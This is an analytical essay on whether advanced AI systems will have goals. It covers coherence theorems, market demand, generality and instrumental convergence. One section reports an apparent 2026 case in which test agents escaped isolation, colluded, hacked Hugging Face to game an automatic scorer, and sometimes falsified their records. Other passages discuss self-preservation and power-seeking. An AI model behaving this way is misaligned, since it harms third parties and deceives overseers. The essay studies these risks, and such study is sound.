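The coherence argument extends this to preferences in general. It relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

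- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.

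The argument's next premises are that an agent that violates these axioms will sometimes give up something it values and get nothing in return, and that a sufficiently advanced AI won't do that. Its conclusion is that such an AI will behave like an expected utility maximiser.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, EJT objects that no theorem shows that violating the axioms leads to losing something for nothing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. Other cited results do concern sure losses, but they are about beliefs or assume part of what they would have to prove. For instance, an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but this doesn't limit what the agent wants. EJT traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which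 left out the completeness axiom.

Completeness is the weak point. EJT gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You may have no preference between them, and still have none if somebody adds a dollar to the egg. Someone who was exactly indifferent would then prefer the egg, so a person who still has no preference has a gap in their preferences. No utility function can represent those preferences, because if u(egg) = u(album), then u(egg plus a dollar) has to be greater than u(album).

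There is a money pump for these agents too, which EJT credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent can take the egg now or wait. If it waits, it can have either the album or the egg minus a dollar. It might wait, since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album, and then take the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that. It would then be a dollar worse off than if it had taken the egg at the start.

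But the agent's preferences never forced it to do this. It can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If it has passed up the egg, it then takes the album and loses nothing. The policy would make the agent act against its own preferences only if it ruled out the album because the agent preferred the egg, and left an option that was worse than the album. Both later options would then be worse than the egg, so an agent that could foresee this would have taken the egg at the start.

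This protection works only if the agent knows what offers are coming and has no cycles in its preferences. The agent in the first money pump could also adopt the policy and refuse A with 97 in cash after trading away A with 100. But it would then be stuck with B, which it likes less, so here the policy does conflict with its preferences.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. According to EJT, his arguments for the other three assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. His argument for continuity is also doubtful. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a 1% risk of disaster, and still pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be unwise, but each payment does reduce the risk of disaster.

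EJT's objection is sound. It shows that an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking everything on a single scale, but it doesn't show that advanced AI systems will lack goals. The agent in the example still prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, and it might go to great lengths to get either the egg or the album.

### What exploitation costs

A committee can have cyclic preferences, like the agent in the first money pump, even if none of its members does. Suppose one member ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Companies and parliaments have made decisions by majority vote for centuries without anyone using such a cycle to take all their money. To exploit a cycle, somebody has to know about it, control the right goods, and make the offers in the right order before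 the victim notices.

There are also easier ways to take advantage of people, such as lying to them or threatening them, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Full consistency also takes a lot of computation. An agent that considers ten yes-or-no facts about the world has to deal with 1,024 possible situations, and one that considers a hundred has to deal with more than 10³⁰, so exact maximisation is feasible only for small problems. Developers could often improve a system's performance more by improving its knowledge than by removing its last inconsistencies. We should expect training to remove inconsistencies that come up often and significantly hurt performance, but we have little reason to expect it to remove the rest.

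Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function applies even to the victim of a money pump, who may have wanted exactly that series of trades. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

Shah argues in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments describe how an agent should pursue any preferences it has, but don't show that it must have preferences. A program can choose its actions by rules that don't rate their consequences, and Shah thinks a very intelligent program could do so too.

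### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace replied to Shah in an article for AI Impacts that coherence can matter without strictly ruling anything out, as long as it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also argued that whether a system is coherent depends on its actual motives as well as on what it does. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than they had at $5. You could make up a utility function that these purchases maximise. But if the assistant really just wants its user to have money and a good membership, both it and the people who built it have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

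Grace expects such changes to leave a system much as it was, but less conflicted. If it sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to end up with an unrelated goal, such as twitching on the ground in a particular pattern. Because inconsistency wastes effort, the changed system will usually push harder for what it already wanted. Similarly, a company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans gets less done than one that sticks with any of them.

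She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and people are evidence that it can be weak. In the Allais paradox, many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the two choices imply

$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})>0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})\quad\text{and}\quad 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})>0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})$$

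which cannot both be true. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make these choices.

In her later list of counterarguments, Grace notes that a system's attempts to make its preferences consistent can also fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Its preferences still form a cycle, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but now values bananas, oranges and pears equally. She guesses that such failures are less common than successful repairs.

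Her 2021 reply gives good reason to expect that a system with preferences will tend to become more consistent. It doesn't explain where the preferences come from, and she accepts that the argument may not apply to a system that has none. Defenders of the coherence argument often answer by pointing to training. When developers score a system on the results it achieves, a system that goes in circles and wastes its resources gets a low score, and training makes that behaviour less common. This is a good answer, but it relies mostly on the scoring rather than on the coherence argument. Training produces a concern for results because developers chose to reward results, and whether they keep doing so depends on what people want from AI.

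### What users pay for

Users want AI systems to get things done, and they can hand a whole job to a system that pursues the objective itself. A system without goals could do almost the same mental work, but a person would have to work out what the objective required and ask for each piece. Grace describes the advantage of a goal-directed system as automating this high-level strategy. Shah rejects the argument from coherence but thinks it quite likely, for this reason, that superintelligent systems will be goal-directed by default.

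Training could produce such a system without anyone writing a goal into it. Suppose developers train a software agent on 100 programming tasks and reward it whenever the finished program passes its tests. In 40 of the tasks, something goes wrong along the way, such as a missing file. An agent that stops at the first problem completes 60 tasks, while one that looks for another route, and finds one half the time, completes 80. Because looking for another route is rewarded more often, reinforcement learning makes the agent more inclined to do it over many rounds.

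Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. By "want" they mean that a system reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

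The claim is hard to deny for some kinds of work if wanting is defined this way. Nobody can run a building project for a year without anticipating obstacles and adapting to them. But some impressive achievements don't require steering. A program might prove a difficult theorem and print the proof without doing anything to influence what happens next. And a system that steers reliably towards finishing a building project may not want anything after the project is finished.

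One objection to the argument from demand is that people could have AI systems complete long jobs without giving any one system a long-term goal. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggests splitting the work between a planner, which spends an hour producing a plan, and an executor, which then spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for whatever comes after. Together they might pursue an aim for months, though no component was trained to pursue anything beyond its own hour. Shah says each component could still be goal-directed within that hour, and a very capable system might do a lot of damage in that time.

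Buyers also have reasons to avoid too much goal-directedness. Grace notes that employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If strongly goal-directed systems tend to fail badly when their goals are slightly off, less goal-directed ones should fail less badly, and customers will notice. She therefore expects buyers to favour a moderate amount of agency, though probably more than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

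Her argument works best for faults that appear early and cost the buyer money. A system that behaves well until it is very capable would give buyers no such warning. In 2022 she also sketched a future in which this gap in the argument matters. In it, companies mostly want systems that transform inputs, like the language model GPT or the image generator DALL-E, and have little interest in systems that act. That part of the sketch now looks wrong, because developers have since put a great deal of work into language-model agents. The popularity of these agents shows that people want systems that complete tasks, but not that they want systems with aims of their own beyond the task.

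Competition could push developers to build more goal-directed systems than users would like. A commenter on Shah's essay argued that goal-directed agents are efficient "for free", whereas any alternative has to be made both efficient and safe, and that competitive pressure might lead designers to change the alternative until it was close to a goal-directed agent anyway. Shah agreed that this was a significant point, but replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is also worth less to its owner, so the alternatives don't have to match it in every other respect. This would discourage developers only if they believed in the danger, and Shah conceded that they might underestimate it or build the system anyway because they were in a race.

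### The example of animals

Humans, and perhaps some other animals, are the only creatures we know of with general intelligence, and all of them pursue goals. This seems to be only weak evidence that intelligence and goals go together, because they all evolved by natural selection, which favours creatures that find food, escape predators and reproduce.

To see how little the sample shows, compare two explanations. On one, general intelligence can't exist without goals. On the other, natural selection gives animals goals whether they are intelligent or not. Both predict that every intelligent animal will have goals, so if E is the observation that they all do,

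$$\frac{P(E\mid\text{intelligence needs goals})}{P(E\mid\text{selection supplies goals})}=\frac{1}{1}=1$$

and the observation favours neither explanation. Adding species doesn't change this. An octopus is a better test than a chimpanzee, because its brain evolved largely independently of ours, but natural selection shaped it too. Simple animals count slightly in favour of the explanation from selection. A worm that crawls towards food has something like a goal and very little intelligence, so in evolution goals seem to have come first.

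Natural selection shows that selecting for success can produce goal pursuit without a designer who intends it. How far this applies to AI depends on how closely training resembles natural selection. Reinforcement learning on long tasks resembles it in one important way, since both favour whatever succeeds. Next-word prediction resembles it less, because the model's score depends on how accurate its predictions are, not on whether it has brought anything about.

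### Whether drives must be built in

Some people draw the opposite lesson from evolution. They argue that animals want to survive, and sometimes to dominate, because evolution gave them those drives, and that a machine won't have such drives unless engineers put them there, however intelligent it is.

This objection is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone would make a machine ambitious or afraid of death. A chess program has no drive to avoid being switched off, and making it better at chess wouldn't give it one. But the objection assumes that engineers decide which drives a system has. With neural networks, engineers choose the data and the scoring, and training determines the rest, as in the made-up programming example, where nobody decided to make the agent persistent.

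A model could also pick up human goals from its training data. A model trained to imitate people has to predict what they do, and people pursue goals. To predict how a determined negotiator would act in an unfamiliar situation, it may have to work out what would get the negotiator a better deal. A model that does this has learned the relevant planning, though it doesn't necessarily have the negotiator's goal itself. If a developer then rewards it for good deals, training could build on that planning.

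The claim that drives must be built in is therefore too strong if it means that someone has to put them there on purpose. It is more defensible to say that a system's goals have to come from somewhere, whether its programming, training or instructions. We have no reason to expect a system to want to survive if it was never rewarded for surviving and has no task that surviving would help it do.

### Capable systems with weaker goals, or none

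Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. Grace describes a range of systems, from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to one that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She calls anything that pushes towards an outcome without fully maximising a utility function a pseudo-agent. Every real agent, including every human, is a pseudo-agent, because full maximisation would take too much computation.

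Her "weak pseudo-agents" push towards an outcome without looking for new ways to bring it about. For example, a household robot might run on a huge number of reflexes, each specifying a movement for a particular situation. It could keep a house tidy for years but would have no tendency to become more coherent, because none of its reflexes would lead it to think about improving itself. An AI whose job is to make Walmart profitable might likewise draw up strategies and forecasts as a manager does, without ever considering a plan to take control of people's brains.

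A robot of this kind, however, would have no way to handle a situation its reflexes didn't cover, and much of an advanced system's value comes from finding new ways to do things. A company that wants a new drug can't list the right reflexes in advance. But looking for a new drug doesn't require a willingness to use every possible means, and Grace argues that a great deal of useful behaviour may lie between the two extremes.

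Other proposals would leave the goals with people. A commenter on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* described an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and then return its best guess, without considering the answer's effects. Manipulating someone involves predicting how they will react to what you tell them, so this oracle could not manipulate anyone deliberately. The commenter had speculated about how to build one but called it an open problem.

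The same commenter imagined researchers extracting an AI's model of the world and browsing it like an encyclopaedia, which would not act on its own. A doctor could look up Alzheimer's disease and find a clear account of its causes. A politician could enter a hypothetical policy and see how journalists were likely to respond.

Another commenter suggested programs that prove or disprove statements from a database of facts. Shah agreed that these have no goals, but said someone could easily make one part of an agent. If you ask the program which action would produce the highest value of some function, and then take that action, the combination is goal-directed. The same is true of the oracle if its user asks for a plan to make as much money as possible and follows it without understanding it, since the user then does little more than carry out the oracle's plan. So even if people can build a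 very capable system without goals, somebody also has to stop others from adding them.

### From a task to one overriding goal

The reasons for expecting goals give very different support to the three claims that people run together.

| Reason | Some goals | Long-term goals | One fixed, overriding goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Assumes preferences already exist | None | Some pressure towards consistency |
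| Demand | Strong | Moderate, if long tasks pay | Weak |
| Animals | Moderate | Some, from humans | Human behaviour counts against it |

Coherence is no reason to expect long-term goals, because preferences about the next five minutes can be consistent too. Demand gives us some reason to expect them, but training a system on long tasks is difficult. A developer can let an agent attempt a one-hour programming task a million times and reward it at the end of each attempt, but nobody can do that with the job of running a company for ten years. Developers would have to rely on what the system learned from shorter tasks, or find a way to reward progress along the way. A system trained like this might learn to care about distant outcomes, or it might only learn to do well on each piece of work.

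Long-term goals don't have to be fixed either. People save for retirement for decades, but they also change careers, lose interest in old ambitions and balance their work against their families. Some of this flexibility looks exploitable. If an agent wants A on odd days and B on even days, and will pay $1 for each switch, a trader can take $365 from it in a year. Losses like this put some pressure on an agent to be coherent and stop changing its mind.

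A consistent agent can still change what it does every day. Suppose its goal is to give its user whatever they want at the time. If the user wants A on Monday and B on Tuesday, the agent pays to switch, and the money isn't wasted, because the agent has served its user both times. Formally, it has one fixed goal, but it has no reason to hold on to A. Users who want to give new instructions would prefer this agent to one that kept following the old ones. Shah similarly suggests that a system with enough common sense to interpret requests as people intend them wouldn't stop its user from setting a new goal, because it would know the user didn't want to be stopped.

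Shah considers an agent partly goal-directed if it is uncertain about its goal and learns about it from a person. Its goal drives its actions, but the goal comes from somebody else. A commenter compared it to an agent that wants to make a racing car go as fast as possible. Both have to study something carefully, either the person or the car, but only the agent with the car seems likely to acquire dangerous instrumental goals. Shah basically agreed, but accepted that the first agent has to infer what the person wants from what the person does. If it infers this in the wrong way, it will learn some other goal, and he thought the result could be catastrophic.

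## Optimisers for one domain and fully general optimisers

Even a fixed, overriding goal may do little harm if the system can only deal with one subject. The best chess engines have played better than any human for many years, but nobody expects further improvement at chess to make them dangerous. A chess engine is a domain-specific optimiser, because its options, its model and its objective all concern chess. A general optimiser can plan across domains and use means from any of them.

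A system can be narrow or broad in what it can model, in which actions it can consider, and in what its objective is about.

| System | What it can model | Actions it can consider | What its objective is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Chess positions | Legal moves | Chess positions |
| Translation system | Much of the world, as far as texts describe it | Pieces of text to output | The quality of the translation |
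| General agent told to win at chess | Much of the world | Anything it can do with its computer | Winning, however it interprets that |

The translation system is broad in one way and narrow in the other two, so calling a system "narrow" can hide a good deal.

### A chess engine and a general agent

A basic chess engine works by looking ahead. Let E(s) be its estimate of how good position s is for the player whose turn it is, M(s) the set of legal moves there, and s·m the position after move m. The value of a position when the engine looks d moves ahead is

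$$v_0(s)=E(s),\qquad v_d(s)=\max_{m\in M(s)}\bigl[-v_{d-1}(s\cdot m)\bigr]$$

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. Suppose the engine has two moves. After the first, the opponent's reply can leave the engine at +3 or −2. After the second, it can leave the engine at +1 or 0. A good opponent will pick the reply that is worse for the engine, so the first move is worth −2, the second is worth 0, and the engine plays the second.

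A faster computer lets the engine look further ahead. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ sequences of ten moves and about 3.5 × 10²⁹ sequences of twenty, all made up of legal chess moves. Switching off the opponent's computer isn't in M(s), and no chess position represents a computer that is off, so E can't score that outcome. Better estimates and deeper search can't change this, because they only improve the engine's choice among legal moves.

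This limits what the engine can plan, but its moves could still have effects outside chess. Suppose developers trained an engine on the results of real matches, and one odd but legal move happened to crash a rival program. Training would favour that move, and the engine would start winning by crashing its rival without representing crashes. If the rival's programmers then fixed the bug, the engine would have no way to look for another bug.

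Suppose someone gives a general agent a computer and tells it to win a game against a chess program on the same network. It could choose good moves, or download a strong engine and copy its moves. It could also edit the file that records the position, or switch off the other machine so that its opponent runs out of time. The user presumably doesn't want it to do either of the last two. An agent that understands the request as the user meant it will avoid them, but one whose goal is a recorded win has no reason to. More capability makes a chess engine better at chess, but it also gives a general agent more ways to win by means other than chess.

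### Three descriptions of generality

Yudkowsky described intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation in an essay published on 28 October 2008. According to *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later post that reopened discussion of the essay, he proposed dividing a system's power to optimise by the resources it needs, or by the amount of earlier optimisation used to build it. A system that reaches the same result with less therefore counts as more intelligent. "Cross-domain" means finding routes to a goal through parts of the world that seemed unrelated to it. The ratio measures efficiency but not breadth, so an efficient enough chess engine would score well.

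In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two routes to advanced AI by how systems learn. On the task-based route, developers optimise a separate system for each task. On the generalisation-based route, a system uses skills learned on other tasks to handle new ones with little or no specific training. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned to predict the next word and then did well on many other language tasks.

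Ngo expected the task-based route to work well wherever there is plenty of data, as in driving, and perhaps in much of medicine and law. He doubted that it could produce a good chief executive, because there are too few chief executives to learn from and nobody can simulate a company along with its competitors, its government and the next few decades. A system would have to learn from other tasks how to plan and judge people, much as humans run companies with brains that evolved for a different life. He treated the two routes as ends of a spectrum. For example, AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, could also beat humans, whose style of play it had never encountered. One could call playing humans either the same task or a new one.

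Liron Shapira, who writes about AI risk, called a system "goal-complete" if it can take any goal as input and effectively steer the future towards it. He took the idea from computing, where a universal Turing machine can, given the right program, carry out any computation that any other computer can. In the 1970s some video games ran on circuits built for a single game, but today even a toothbrush may contain a general-purpose chip running software. Shapira expects AI to go the same way, with general systems replacing those built for one purpose.

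General-purpose chips won partly by being cheap and very reliable, which weakens the analogy. A general AI system that drives a bus is much harder to test than a standard chip in a microwave, so an engineer may prefer a smaller model that does less. The definition of goal-completeness also has to specify how effective a system must be, because a program that tries random actions forever will eventually reach many goals. And since a goal-complete system gets its goal from outside, building one would show that it could pursue almost any goal, but not which goal it would pursue if nobody gave it one.

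### The cost of generality

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, argues that full generality takes too many resources for us to expect it by default. The system he describes resembles the mind with a goal slot that Belrose and Pope criticise, except that its engine is divided into a model of the world and a planner. The planner uses the model to predict the results of each plan, and a replaceable reward function ranks them. He calls this separation orthogonality. Bostrom's thesis is only about which pairings of goals and abilities are possible, so it could still be true even if the two could not be separated within any individual system.

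Much of reinforcement learning produces systems without this separation. Training adjusts a network until it picks good actions directly, without planning before each one. Millidge describes this as doing the computation for planning in advance. Suppose planning takes 1,000 units of computation per decision, while a network takes a million units to train and then one unit per decision. After about 1,000 decisions, the network has used less computation in total. But if the goal changes every 100 decisions and the network has to learn again each time, planning takes 100,000 units per goal and the network takes over a million. A company should therefore train a network for its task if that task won't change, and use a more flexible system if its tasks keep changing.

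Millidge also says that the disadvantage of generality follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about searching for the best of a set of options. The theorem assumes that every possible way of assigning scores to the options is equally likely. With three options that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments. One program tries the options from left to right, and another from right to left.

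| Tries allowed | Assignments in which the left-to-right program has found a 1 | Same for the right-to-left program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

A program that used the first result to choose its second option would do no better, because the first score carries no information about the others. The theorem extends this to any number of options. Averaged over all possible assignments of scores, no search method beats any other, as long as none tries the same option twice.

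The theorem shows that nothing can be good at every conceivable goal. Most conceivable goals are like requiring each atom in the universe to be in some arbitrary place, and an expert planner would do no better at these, on average, than a machine pressing buttons at random. But the theorem has very little bearing on the goals people care about. Those goals all have to be achieved in the same world, which follows regular laws, so knowledge gained in pursuing one helps with others. Someone who learns a city's streets to deliver post can also use that knowledge to drive a taxi. The theorem assumes there are no such regularities, so we can't use it to work out how hard it is to be good at both jobs.

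Millidge's argument about computation is stronger. He concludes only that there is a trade-off between how well a system does one thing and how many things it can do, and that different designs strike different balances. Whether the future contains one fully general system, several general ones or many specialists depends on how steep the trade-off is at high levels of ability, which he doesn't claim to know.

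### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the most detailed case for specialists. He suggests thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, a model he calls comprehensive AI services. One of these services would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. People who wanted a system that designs bridges would ask the development services to build one, test it, and put it to work. Some of the services would themselves be agents with particular tasks, but Drexler thinks a single all-purpose agent would add nothing of unique value.

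Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system benefits from knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, since these subjects come up in the texts it translates, and it might eventually have far more knowledge than any person. Its task is still to turn one piece of text into another and then stop. Drexler argues that if developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation for translating, because any other use would be waste. On this view, strong optimisation makes a system more focused, whereas in the argument from goal space it is a source of danger.

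Separating development from use also has practical advantages. A translation service doesn't need the means to redesign itself, and developers can test a stable product extensively before they release it. But Drexler warns that bad actors could use powerful services, and that these services could make dangerous general agents easier to build.

His model describes one way people could get general capability without a general agent, but it is a weaker guide to what they would choose to build. Companies now sell the same language models for translating, programming, tutoring and answering medical questions. A developer pays for most of the training once and spreads the cost over many uses, and what a model learns from one kind of text often helps with another. This counts against the view that broad ability is too expensive to be worth having, at least for the range of tasks customers bring.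 It doesn't show that perfect generality is cheap, and companies also sell smaller models for narrower jobs.

Part of Drexler's picture has survived, because many people use these models as services that each do one thing. But in his example, developers train a system only to translate, so the limit is built into the system. When someone asks a general model to translate a letter, the limit comes from the request, and the model could have done something else.

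### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a result that bears on this trade-off. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with some fixed probability. The agent receives a goal as an input and picks actions. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching state 5 and then state 9, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the highest chance any agent could have.

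The theorem is that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out the environment's probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for one that can handle depth 10,001.

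The method is to offer the agent a choice whose best option depends on the unknown probability. For example, a robot might face a door with a faulty latch that opens on 70% of attempts. The robot signals left or right, then tries the door 50 times. It meets its goal if it signalled left and the door opens at most k times, or if it signalled right and the door opens more than k times. The robot can't influence the latch, so it should signal for the more likely result. If k is 10 it should signal right, and if k is 45 it should signal left. The best signal changes at k = 35, which is 70% of 50. A robot that reliably picks the better signal must in some form contain the information that the latch opens 70% of the time, even if no one trained it to predict latches.

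Agents that are good only at goals they must achieve in the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such an agent need not reveal anything about these probabilities. The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment. The model's error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

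The original proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that sometimes act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, and the estimates are less accurate for the same depth. Cifuentes also shows that an agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

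These results help to explain why generality can be an advantage. A model of the environment is useful for any goal in that environment, so an agent that has learned enough to achieve many goals already has information that would help it achieve others. This partly answers Millidge, although an agent could have that information without having a planner that can use it efficiently. The theorem describes only what a general agent must contain, not whether anybody will build one.

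The result also doesn't show what a general agent would want. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older kinds of calculation. Planning derives actions from a goal and a model of the world. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a model. Their method derives the model from behaviour and a known goal. Because the experimenter supplies the goals, the result can't reveal a final goal of the agent's own. Richens and colleagues also caution that it doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

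### Instructed goals and standing goals

A general system that takes its goal from an instruction is therefore different from one with a standing goal, which stays the same whatever the instruction is. The first can be written as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and an instructed goal g. A system with a standing goal U also receives instructions, but it treats them as facts about its situation and picks whichever action it expects to serve U.

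The two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose one assistant simply carries out its instructions, and another has a standing goal of being kept in service. The second may carry out its instructions just as carefully, because users switch off assistants that don't. Their behaviour differs when an instruction conflicts with the standing goal, such as a request to help install the assistant's replacement.

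The random draw in the argument from goal space makes most sense for standing goals. Instructed goals come from people, who ask for bug fixes and holiday plans far more often than for the decimals of pi. An instructed system can still do harm, since somebody can give it a terrible instruction. Training also determines what the instruction leaves out, such as how long the system persists, what it counts as success, and which methods it treats as off limits.

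### Whether a narrow task confines a general system

Giving a general agent a narrow task limits its objective at most. The agent still has the same model of the world and the same available actions, so it can pursue a small task in ways that reach far beyond it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents through a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone on an assigned problem. Some of them instead broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data.

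In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR, which evaluates the risks of AI systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most had a problem that unintended faults in the test had made impossible to solve as set, and they began working together on ways to get a passing score anyway.

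The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers themselves, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. At first people thought the agents were trying to steal the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reported in July that the AI had thought the answer key might be on Hugging Face's servers, and the technology newsletter Platformer later acknowledged that it had misunderstood the reason for the attack.

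This is strong evidence that giving a general system a bounded task doesn't limit the means it will use. The test required nothing outside its own setting, and the agents' apparent aim of passing it was modest. They still attacked another company, because that looked like a way to get useful information. A chess engine could not have done anything comparable. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, so a simple misunderstanding of the instructions doesn't explain it. Confining such a system requires limiting what it can reach, much as a water heater has a fuse that cuts the power whatever its controller does. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but that barrier failed.

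The evidence about final goals is much less clear, because three different explanations would each lead us to expect attempts to fool the scorer. The agents may have been pursuing the task they were given, with "pass the test" as a proxy for what OpenAI wanted. They may have had a standing goal of getting high scores, acquired in training. Or they may have had no standing goal, only a habit of looking for another way when a problem seems impossible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that training had made the agents very persistent even when tasks look impossible.

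Some agents also risked failing their own test to get information for the others, which would be surprising if each agent cared only about its own score. But many of them believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The agents also behaved differently from one another. One promised to run a risky experiment, then backed out because it might spoil its own result. The LessWrong version of the METR report describes another that refused to take part in the attack because it judged the attack to be malicious.

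Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, interprets the incident more boldly. He writes in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that the agents could "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". The agents did take on new projects after contact with one another. But an agent that stops working on its own problem and helps to study the scorer may have changed only its instrumental goal, like someone who stops looking for a key and starts picking the lock. Showing that final goals had changed would require cases in which the new project no longer served the old aim. The best candidates would be any agents that gave up a real chance of passing.

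The investigation has limits. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators concentrated on those that joined the shared discussions, so their findings don't describe a typical agent. They had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, agents had in places falsified what they did.

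METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should try to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering both questions would help to distinguish a habit from a standing goal. For example, if agents went to the same lengths when no one was scoring them, a standing goal of getting high scores would be a poor explanation.

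## How many goals are incompatible with human survival

A goal can lead to harm without mentioning it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, only had to pass a test. A system whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and one whose goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay could use more computers to check its count. Neither can continue if someone switches it off. The tendency for different goals to make the same things useful is called instrumental convergence, and it is the main support for the claim that most goals are deadly.

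In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual candidates are survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping one's final goals as they are. For example, a system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to keep that goal, because it would expect to make fewer if someone changed what it wanted. Most of these instrumental goals are kinds of power, so much of the later debate is about whether AI systems would seek power.

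### From useful to catastrophic

Power can be useful to an agent that never seeks it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Goal realisation:** power would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for many different goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
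- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Few people dispute that power is useful, but Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, more power doesn't promote a goal that the agent is already certain to achieve.

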